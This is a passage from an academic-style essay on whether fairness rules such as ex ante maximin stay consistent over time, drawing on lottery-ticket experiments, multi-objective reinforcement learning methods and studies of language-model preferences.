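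Maximin makes this problem worse. Suppose there is one dose for Ann, Bob and Cy, and the hospital draws a red, white or blue ticket with equal probability. Treating a different patient for each colour gives everyone a one-third chance. But suppose the agent chooses its response to red while expecting to treat Ann on white and blue. Whatever it does on red, at least one of Bob and Cy will have no chance, so the lowest expectation stays at 0 and the agent has no reason to change its response. It would gain by changing its responses to two colours together. To show that an agent that chooses its responses one at a time has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it avoids such coordination failures.

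Their more detailed theorem replaces part of this assumption with the agent's reasoning about its own procedure, but it also has strong conditions. Each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must know which decision rule it follows. It must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it knew what that action would be, though it need not know. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This foresight condition matters especially for the weights in the dose example. An agent that misjudges Ann's likely gains will choose the wrong weights, and its successor may then treat the same person every time.

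Limited foresight is also a reason not to fix the plan as early as possible. An agent that has had little time to think may have almost arbitrary beliefs, and Demski and colleagues question whether it should be bound by what it would have committed to at that stage. They want an agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with the predictor and a biased coin. The agent watches some practice tosses, so it can estimate the chance of heads before the toss that counts. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use its estimate and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay. A program that allots a dose should likewise distinguish what it has learned about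 the patients from the chances they have already had. Ann's measured gain should change the decision if the plan made no provision for it, but Bob's winning the toss shouldn't, because the plan was about that toss.

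## What people with fairness preferences do when offered commitment

An agent that ranks plans by ex ante maximin wants to commit to its plan before the coin lands, because it foresees that it will change its mind. If people who like to even out chances reason the same way, they should want to commit too. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Fair Isn't Fair* by asking people to divide lottery tickets between two poor families, then offering some of them a way to prevent themselves from changing the division later.

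### Twenty tickets and two families

In the simplest version of the task, there are ten red tickets and ten blue ones, and one of the 20 wins a cash prize. Household A already holds all the red tickets, though it did nothing to earn them. Someone must divide the blue tickets between household A and household B. Most people give all ten to B, so that each household has an equal chance of winning. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, but not which one it is, and may divide the blue tickets again, most give five to each household.

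Each decision looks fair, but together they give A a 75% chance of winning. A wins if the ticket is red, which happens half the time, and has an even chance if it is blue, because A holds five of the ten blue tickets. B's chance falls to 25%. At the start, ex ante maximin scores the plan to leave the blue tickets with B at 0.5 and the plan to divide them again at 0.25.

The second decision also makes the first one pointless, because the first division matters only if a blue ticket wins, and in that case the person replaces that division. Giving each household five blue tickets at the start would have produced the same 75% and 25% chances, yet few people choose this division when all 20 tickets can still win.

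In the experiment, 702 people at the University of California, San Diego divided lottery tickets between two real households in Kenya, A and B. The winning household received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. Subjects saw photographs of 16 similar households but were not told which two were A and B, so they had no reason to favor either. A computer had already allotted ten tickets, in proportions that changed from round to round, and each subject allotted the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to A and two to B, a subject could offset this by giving two to A and eight to B, or could ignore it and split their own tickets evenly.

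Andreoni and colleagues call offsetting "ex ante fair" and the even split "ex post fair", but the second label has little to do with ex post rules. As with the single dose, ex post maximin ranks every division of the tickets equally, both before and after the news. A subject who was indifferent in this way might make any choice, including switching, so the researchers tested for real preferences by offering some subjects a larger prize for the winning family if they moved all ten of their tickets to the household they had favored less. Subjects turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of decisions and an extra $5 in 47%.

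### How often people switch

The main treatments had 239 subjects, who each completed eight rounds. In the last four, they allotted their tickets before learning anything about the winner. If one of their own tickets had won, they then got an unexpected chance to confirm or change the allocation. In 44.3% of these cases, subjects first offset the computer's tickets and then switched to an even split. They kept the offsetting allocation, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2%.

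Experience made little difference. Some subjects had already completed rounds in which they learned, before allotting their tickets, that one of those tickets had won. The even split was the most common choice in those rounds. In rounds without this information, the same subjects still mostly offset the computer's tickets and then changed their allocations afterwards. Across the four treatments, subjects changed between 53% and 70% of the allocations they could revisit.

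When the researchers asked for reasons, nearly everyone who had switched from offsetting to an even split said they had wanted equal chances both times. One wrote that they had used "the same logic as I did before". Nobody mentioned any tension between the two decisions.

In a separate treatment, subjects could either keep their revised allocation with a slightly smaller prize for the families or return to their first allocation with the full $10. They kept the revision 56% of the time, even though doing so reduced the prize by 10 cents. This resembles the doctor's second payment in the hospital case, except that here the money came from the families.

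### Two explanations for the same switch

One explanation is that these people care about each household's overall chance but recalculate it after the news, as the doctor who uses ex ante maximin does. If so, they are dynamically inconsistent.

The other is that they follow a simple rule of evening things up when luck has treated equally deserving people unequally. Before the draw, they apply this rule to all 20 tickets, so they offset the computer's allocation. After the news, they apply it to the ten tickets that can still win, so they split them evenly. Andreoni and colleagues call this a naive deontological rule, meaning that people who follow it judge an act by whether it conforms to a duty, without considering the combined results of several acts. They have followed the rule throughout, so they have nothing to regret.

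Both explanations predict the same switch, so the researchers needed situations in which the predictions differ. They also considered resolute people, who judge everything by the chances at the start.

| What the person wants | If offered commitment | If asked in advance what to do should one of their tickets win |
|---|---|---|
| Equal overall chances, recalculated after news | Commits, if they foresee switching | Repeats the first allocation |
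| To follow the equality rule in each decision | Keeps the option to change | Plans an even split |
| Equal overall chances, counted from the start | Is indifferent | Repeats the first allocation |

The first prediction about commitment depends on subjects foreseeing that they will switch, since a naive chooser sees no need to commit. The researchers therefore gave subjects several rounds to notice their own switching before offering them commitment.

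### Who wants to commit

In the commitment treatment, 72 subjects first played four rounds with surprise revisions. In the next four, after choosing an allocation, they had to say whether they definitely wanted a chance to revise it later, definitely did not want one, or did not care. They preferred commitment 40.6% of the time, preferred flexibility 30.2%, and were indifferent 29.2%.

These figures are weak evidence that more people want to be stopped from switching than want to be free to switch, because the people who chose commitment were mostly not the ones who needed it. Every subject had two chances to revise in the first four rounds. Those who switched from offsetting to an even split both times later chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment 17% of the time. Those who never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time and flexibility 12% of the time. Andreoni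 and colleagues suspect that many subjects who never revised chose commitment to avoid entering the same answer twice.

Offering commitment reduced switching. Subjects revised 36.8% of the allocations that would have been open to revision without commitment, compared with 65.3% in the first four rounds. This doesn't show that switchers wanted to be stopped, because any offer that closes many decisions will reduce revisions. About 55% of decisions were closed, including those closed by a coin toss because the subject was indifferent. If these had been a random selection, the revision rate would have fallen to about 29%. The smaller actual drop fits the finding that people inclined to revise tended to keep that option open. When subjects had asked for flexibility, they revised 85.4% of the time.

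In a second group of 79 subjects, 36% chose commitment and 34% chose flexibility. About 80% refused to give up their preferred option to add 25 cents to the prize. This makes it harder to attribute all the demand for commitment to convenience, since people would have to care more about avoiding a few clicks than about a small gift to a poor family. Some subjects probably wanted protection from their later choices, and Andreoni and colleagues accept that a minority fits the first explanation.

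### Planning the switch before any news arrives

The test of advance planning is more decisive, because subjects give their instructions before getting the news that supposedly changes people's minds. In this treatment, 46 subjects allotted their tickets as before. The researchers then returned to each allocation and asked the subject what should happen if one of the subject's own tickets won.

The instructions and the first allocation both specify what should happen if one of the person's own tickets wins. The allocation has no effect otherwise, so someone who gave all ten tickets to B and cares about overall chances should repeat that choice in the instructions, even if they would be tempted to switch later.

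Most subjects did not use their instructions to commit to offsetting the computer's tickets. Their first allocations offset the tickets 66% of the time, but their instructions called for an even split 57% of the time and for offsetting only 16%. The proportions were similar among subjects who revised after real news. The ex ante maximin doctor is a poor model of these subjects because she would have written "follow the coin" in her instructions, however she behaved afterwards.

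Subjects may have switched because they failed to work out the overall chances, which requires combining two stages of a lottery. Andreoni and colleagues distinguish this mistake from a deliberate view that the two decisions are ethically different, and they don't claim to know how common each is. They also gave 61 subjects an easier task, in which a coin toss determined whether the families received the computer's division of $10 or the subject's, so subjects could see both possible results directly. Switching became less common, but subjects still revised 42.6% of their choices, and moving from offsetting to an even split was as common as choosing an even split both times. Confusion about compound lotteries therefore can't explain all of the switching.

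### When the money is one's own

Andreoni and colleagues know of only one earlier experiment with evidence on this kind of inconsistency, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2016). Its 202 subjects played in pairs, with their own payoffs at stake. A random draw proposed either €9 for the first player and €1 for the second, or the reverse. If both players accepted, they received those amounts. Otherwise they received €2 each. If both accepted whichever proposal was drawn, each had an expected payoff of €5, but the player who lost the draw could then get €2 instead of €1 by refusing.

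About 42% of the subjects who decided before the draw were willing to accept the division that favored the other player, while about 27% of those who faced that division after the draw accepted it. The difference was only marginally significant.

The subjects who decided first also got a chance to reconsider. About a fifth changed their decision, most of them moving toward equal payments or more money for themselves. Of the 21 who had agreed to the bad division and then drew it, ten withdrew their agreement, which is a high proportion but of a small group.

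Andreoni and colleagues name three reasons why these reversals might have little to do with fairness. Players can reward or encourage each other's cooperation only before the draw. Afterwards, a losing player can find a self-serving reason to object. Players may also change their beliefs about what the other person will do. None of these reasons applies to a third party dividing tickets between strangers, so the Kenyan lottery is better evidence about moral rules. But it is weaker evidence about what people do when they have to give something up to keep a fair plan. The earlier experiment offered neither commitment nor advance planning.

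### Later experiments

No direct replication of the ticket experiment seems to have appeared since 2020, but later work offers partial support. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) let subjects set the odds between an outcome that favored themselves and one that favored a partner. Between 50% and 60% of subjects, depending on the measure, consistently tried to make the chances fairer. This suggests that the preference for sharing chances is common even when it is costly, but the task doesn't test whether people would stand by the result.

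Moral commitment has received more attention in research on self-serving beliefs. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied whether people want to limit their own ability to form convenient beliefs that excuse selfish behavior. Among more than 9,000 participants, 30% preferred to limit it and over 40% preferred to enable it, even at a cost. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) registered a laboratory replication under the same title, with a start date in February 2026. In both the original study and the ticket experiment, a large group wanted to keep a freedom that commitment would have removed, although those in the original study had a selfish reason to keep it.

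*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* combines brokerage records with experiments and finds that people plan to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, then do the opposite. More of them accept a risk when they can commit to their original strategy. They seem to regard their later behavior as a failure to follow a plan they still endorse. By contrast, most of the people who repeatedly switched tickets showed no sign of seeing their switching that way.

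### Whether a program would want the lock

The ticket experiment is consistent with the earlier argument about binding, which applies to agents that rank whole plans by people's expected welfare. It shows that someone can even out chances, and then do so again, without ranking plans this way. A person who follows the equality rule in each decision would refuse the lock, because it would stop them from doing what they expect to think is right.

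A program could have either rule. If it used ex ante maximin to allot the tickets, it would give B all the blue ones and install a successor that left them there. If it followed the equality rule, it would approve a successor that split them again, so the rule would be reflectively consistent in this case despite giving A a 75% chance. We can't infer which rule a program has from how students in San Diego behaved. The students were also dividing small sums between strangers, and a program may calculate overall chances that they overlooked.

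The popularity of switching does not make it rational either. Bradley and Stefánsson's defense of fair chances favors leaving the blue tickets with B, since splitting them again takes away half of the chance B was given. Someone who switches has to argue instead that fairness concerns only the tickets that can still win. It would help to know how many people would argue this after hearing that their two fair decisions leave one family with three times the other's chance.

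## What happens in artificial agents that have been built

Engineers who train a program to allocate resources must write its rule as a formula, whereas students dividing lottery tickets can leave theirs vague. If the program's choices affect several people, the engineers must choose between ex ante and ex post rules.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually improves its policy, which determines how it acts in each situation. It usually learns to maximise its expected total reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it receives a list of rewards, which can contain one for each person. Engineers need a function W that turns the list into a single score, and must decide when to apply it.

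*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the options for applying W. "Scalarised expected returns", the ex ante order, takes the expectation of each person's total reward over a complete run and then applies W. "Expected scalarised returns", the ex post order, applies W to the totals from each complete run and then takes the expectation. A program can also apply W to the rewards from each step and add up the results. All three methods agree if W is a weighted sum.

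Mertens and colleagues recommend the ex ante order for a policy that runs many times, such as one that schedules a company's video processing, and the ex post order for a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Repetition helps fairness between people only if the same people come back. A hospital that sees two new patients every day, for example, can have equal averages while half of its patients get nothing.

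### One dose a day

Suppose a hospital has one dose a day for two days, and Ann and Bob each need one on both days. Each dose is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The program that allots the doses follows ex post maximin, so it tries to maximise the expected value of the lower of their two totals.

| Policy | Possible totals (Ann, Bob) | Expected lowest total | Lowest expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
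| Always treat Ann | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| On day two, treat whoever missed out on day one | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The coin scores only 0.5 because the same patient wins both tosses half the time. Ex ante maximin, shown in the last column, gives the coin the maximum score, so an agent following that rule has no reason to remember what happened on day one.

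A program that knows which day it is but has no memory could also score 1, by treating Ann on day one and Bob on day two. This stops working if chance decides which of them can reach the hospital on day one, because any fixed choice for day two then repeats the first day's patient half the time.

The standard learning method values a situation by adding the next reward to the expected value of the situation that follows. This recursion lets it work backwards one step at a time. It can't find the best policy here because a dose has no fixed reward. A dose for Bob on day two raises the lowest total by 1 if Ann had the first dose and by 0 if Bob did. Under ex ante rules, the value of a dose for Bob depends on what he can expect on every other branch, so the program has to adjust its whole policy at once.

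Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, repair the recursion for ex post rules. They add everyone's running total to the program's description of its situation, and reward each action by the change it makes to the score,

W(R + r) − W(R),

where R is the list of totals so far and r is the list of new rewards. In the hospital, treating Ann on day one earns min(1, 0) − min(0, 0) = 0. Treating Bob on day two then earns min(1, 1) − min(1, 0) = 1, while treating Ann again earns 0. These rewards add up to the final score, so the ordinary method works again. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops a general theory of such methods and tests a program that keeps a running total on simple grid worlds and the video game Pong.

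Mertens and colleagues say that ex ante rules also need the running totals, but Kim and colleagues find the totals redundant for these rules. Kim and colleagues seem to be right if the policy can depend on the time and choose randomly between actions, because everyone's expected total depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

### Fairness in every run or on average

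Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) had already made the importance of memory clear in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained programs to maximise expected Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's totals, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. They calculated welfare for each run before averaging (the ex post order) because a policy can be fair on average but unfair in every run.

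In their example, one of n people receives a reward of 1 at random, and the program must then give 1 to everyone except one person. A program that records who has already benefited leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with 1. A program without memory leaves out the right person at most 1/n of the time. Otherwise somebody gets nothing, which makes the Nash welfare 0. With 100 people, the expected Nash welfare is therefore 1 with memory and at most 0.01 without it.

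Fan and colleagues also prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best is computationally intractable, even when nothing is random. The problem includes allocating indivisible goods among people, which is already intractable when the goal is to maximise Nash welfare. The ex ante version can be solved efficiently if the policy can randomise, which gives engineers a practical reason to prefer ex ante rules, whatever they think about fairness.

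Their own method, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates what each person will receive after each possible action. It adds what that person has already received and chooses the action whose totals give the highest W. The researchers tested it on a simulated taxi that serves several routes and on a game in which the program gathers gold, gems and swords. The method achieved the highest average Nash welfare in both. The best weighted sum did worst in the taxi task because no weights made the taxi serve every route. In the gathering game, raising the value of a sword to 50 made the weighted-sum program neglect gems, while the Nash program gathered much the same mixture as before.

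However, the method doesn't always achieve its stated aim. It evaluates the future ex ante, because it estimates future rewards as averages. Suppose nobody has received anything yet, and the program can either give Ann and Bob 0.4 each or take a gamble that gives 1 to one of them at random. The gamble's average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a Nash welfare of 0.5, so the program gambles. But one of them always gets nothing, so the gamble's expected Nash welfare is 0. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that they lead to the best policy.

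Choosing step by step can also defeat an ex ante aim. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows that when actions have random results, such programs may miss the best ex ante policy. They may even learn a policy that is worse on some objectives and better on none, much as Gustafsson's ex ante prioritarian left both people expecting less.

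Researchers still disagree about which order is fairer. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) reject Fan and colleagues' choice to maximise expected welfare, arguing that it can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two orders give different results, but it doesn't favour either one. As in the debate over Diamond's coin, the question is whether fairness concerns people's prospects or their outcomes.

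### Policies that a program computes once

Kim and colleagues give an example whose scores are consistent with three options, which give two people totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Their rule adds the logarithms of the totals, so it ranks results by the product of the two totals. Ex post, when the rule is applied to actual totals, (4, 4) is best because its product is 16, compared with 9 for the others. Ex ante, when the rule is applied to expected totals, the best policy is a coin toss between the two unequal options, because each person then expects 5 and the product is 25. Adding the totals with equal weights would favor either unequal option, with a sum of 10 instead of 8.

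If the coin selects (9, 1) and the program applies the ex ante rule again before acting, that option scores 9 and (4, 4) scores 16, so the program would abandon the result of the toss, as the doctor with the older drug does. But most trained policies don't replan. Training fixes the probability of each action in each situation, and the program acts on those probabilities. This makes it resolute without a lock or a reason to respect the toss.

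Over 100 runs of a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, Kim and colleagues' ex post policy consistently served both groups within each run. The ex ante policy served only the first group in some runs and only the second in others, so the groups did equally well only on average. In one case where the taxi had already served the first group three times by step 25, the ex post policy switched to the second group, while the ex ante policy kept serving the first.

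If the program instead recomputed the ex ante objective at step 25, considering only future rewards, it could randomise again between the groups. The policy's consistency therefore depends on when the computation happens, and an engineer could make the policy inconsistent without changing W by adding a planner that runs at every step. Kim and colleagues also combine the two orders by applying one nonlinear function to each run's totals and another to the resulting averages. The outer function brings back the replanning problem, even though the program keeps a record of past rewards.

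Other researchers have formalised resolute, naive and sophisticated policies for agents whose impatience changes over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in any task that eventually ends, these agents have both a resolute policy and a sophisticated policy that don't randomise. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' example shows that an ex ante welfare rule may need a coin toss to be resolute. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) trains agents to be sophisticated by treating an agent's decisions at different times as moves by different players in a game.

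### What the program has to remember

Final totals don't show how long people had to wait. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan. But if we add up the smaller running total from the end of each month, the sum is 60,000 for the first plan and 100,000 for the second.

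Engineers therefore have to decide both how to measure fairness and how often. Once they have, a program that maximises the expected score of its complete history is an ex post agent, and it has no reason to abandon its plans as long as it remembers enough of that history.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track a measure of how each person is doing if and only if the measure takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute its current value from the history. Totals that can grow without limit don't meet this condition, but totals over a fixed number of steps do.

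One experiment compared several kinds of memory in a simulated doughnut shop, where a program allots one doughnut per step for 100 steps among five customers who come and go. A method called FairQCM stores how many doughnuts each customer has had. After each step, it also calculates what the same action would have led to if the counts had been different, and learns from those imagined cases. It achieved higher Nash welfare than a program that stored the same counts without the imagined cases, and than one that relied on a neural network's own memory. It also did best in a simulated lending task that rewarded giving two groups equal numbers of loans. So a program that stores the right information may still need a lot of experience to learn how to use it.

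*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the memory small by giving less weight to older benefits. If the weight of each dose halves every day, the record of a patient who gets one dose a day stays below 2, however long the program runs.

Fading changes what the program treats as fair. Suppose Ann gets a dose every day for ten days, nobody gets one for the next nine, and Bob gets one on day 20. Ann's record is then about 0.002 and Bob's is 1, so the program would give Ann priority, even though she has had ten doses and he has had one. Giving her priority may be reasonable when the program allocates meals, but not when it allocates a cure.

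Mertens and colleagues argue that one program may need several timescales at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three toxic tasks for a month. The most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day on the worst task. This is below the level of 25 at which daily harm rises steeply, but it adds up to 525 over 30 days, above the monthly level of 400. Either of the other workers would absorb 28 or 56 units a day on that task. Rotating the workers evens out their totals but exposes some of them to dangerous daily doses. Neither a daily nor a monthly score is therefore enough.

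### Adding up objectives with different discount rates

A weighted sum can also produce reversals over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that adds up two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by 10%.

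| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount rates, no combined ranking with fixed weights can satisfy expected utility, dynamic consistency and Pareto indifference. The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent works. The program needs to store only one extra number per objective.

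Like Hayashi's updating formula, this makes the agent consistent by changing how much each party counts. After ten steps, the weight on play falls to about 0.3% of the weight on work. If the two objectives belonged to two people, the impatient person would soon have almost no influence.

Pitis proposes that an agent mix some of its original weights back in at every step rather than follow its first plan forever. In a version where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, the first plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standard. If the agent keeps 90% of the updated weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standard. A small departure from consistency can therefore give later preferences much more influence while losing little value by the first day's standard.

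### Changing a trained program's rule

None of these programs chooses its own rule. Siddique and colleagues come closest to testing a change of rule. They start with a policy trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards and steer it towards a generalized Gini rule, which gives the most weight to whoever is worst off.

Siddique and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and add a second network that estimates how each action would affect the Gini score. The system uses these estimates to adjust the action probabilities that the policy outputs. They report that this makes outcomes substantially fairer while preserving performance on the original task. The method requires a separate reward for each person, so it can't work if the system receives only their sum.

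The experiment shows that engineers can take a program trained on a sum and make it act on a more egalitarian rule without retraining it. The experiment doesn't test the earlier argument about successors, because the original policy never evaluates the change and has no way to accept or refuse it.

### What language models' choices reveal

Researchers infer language models' preferences from their choices because the models have no written welfare function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) examines whether a single utility function can account for a model's choices across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences and fit expected utility more closely.

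This is evidence about whether models take expected values, but not about whether they sum over persons, since a model that followed ex post maximin would fit expected utility too. Choices between single gambles also don't show whether a model would carry out a plan after learning how a coin landed.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. For each model, the researchers fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies, then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average, and the preferences passed checks for transitivity. The study nevertheless concludes that there is a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior. A model with such a gap might consistently rank one plan above another but make no effort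 to protect the plan it ranks higher.

Other tests find less consistent preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios. They could nearly always choose, and they respected stochastic dominance, so they didn't pick portfolios that were worse at every level of risk. But when the portfolios were identical, some models almost always chose based on position.

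The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. This condition differs from Independence, which concerns mixing gambles. Some versions of partial aggregation also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a third option can change which claims count as relevant. But position bias is a simpler explanation for the models' violations than partial aggregation, and the violations were largest in the models with the strongest bias.

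*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on four axioms, including Independence. Such tests need careful interpretation because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, the Allais choices don't have to violate Independence. On Isaac Levi's account, they can come from someone who is unable to compare some of the options. A researcher who sees only the choices can't tell whether the agent violates Independence or is unable to compare the options.

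Sequential tests come closer to testing whether an agent keeps to a plan. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps, which ends the task, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. An agent that waits 95% of the time at each step reaches the end in only about 36% of runs. But the task has no chance events that could change a welfare rule's ranking, and nobody else's welfare is at stake, so an agent that always waits might still toss a second coin for a patient who lost the first toss.

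None of these studies gives a language model a non-aggregative rule and then offers it a different one. Researchers could test this using the case of the hospital with the older drug. They could tell a model to follow ex ante maximin and let it choose, before the toss, the instructions for a copy that will act afterwards. As with the program that chose its successor, the assigned rule ranks instructions to follow the coin above instructions to apply the same rule afresh or to maximise total welfare. If the model chose to follow the coin, that might show only that it can do the arithmetic. Choosing to maximise total welfare would be more surprising, because the assigned rule gives no reason to prefer it, and the researchers could then investigate whether the preference came from the model's training.
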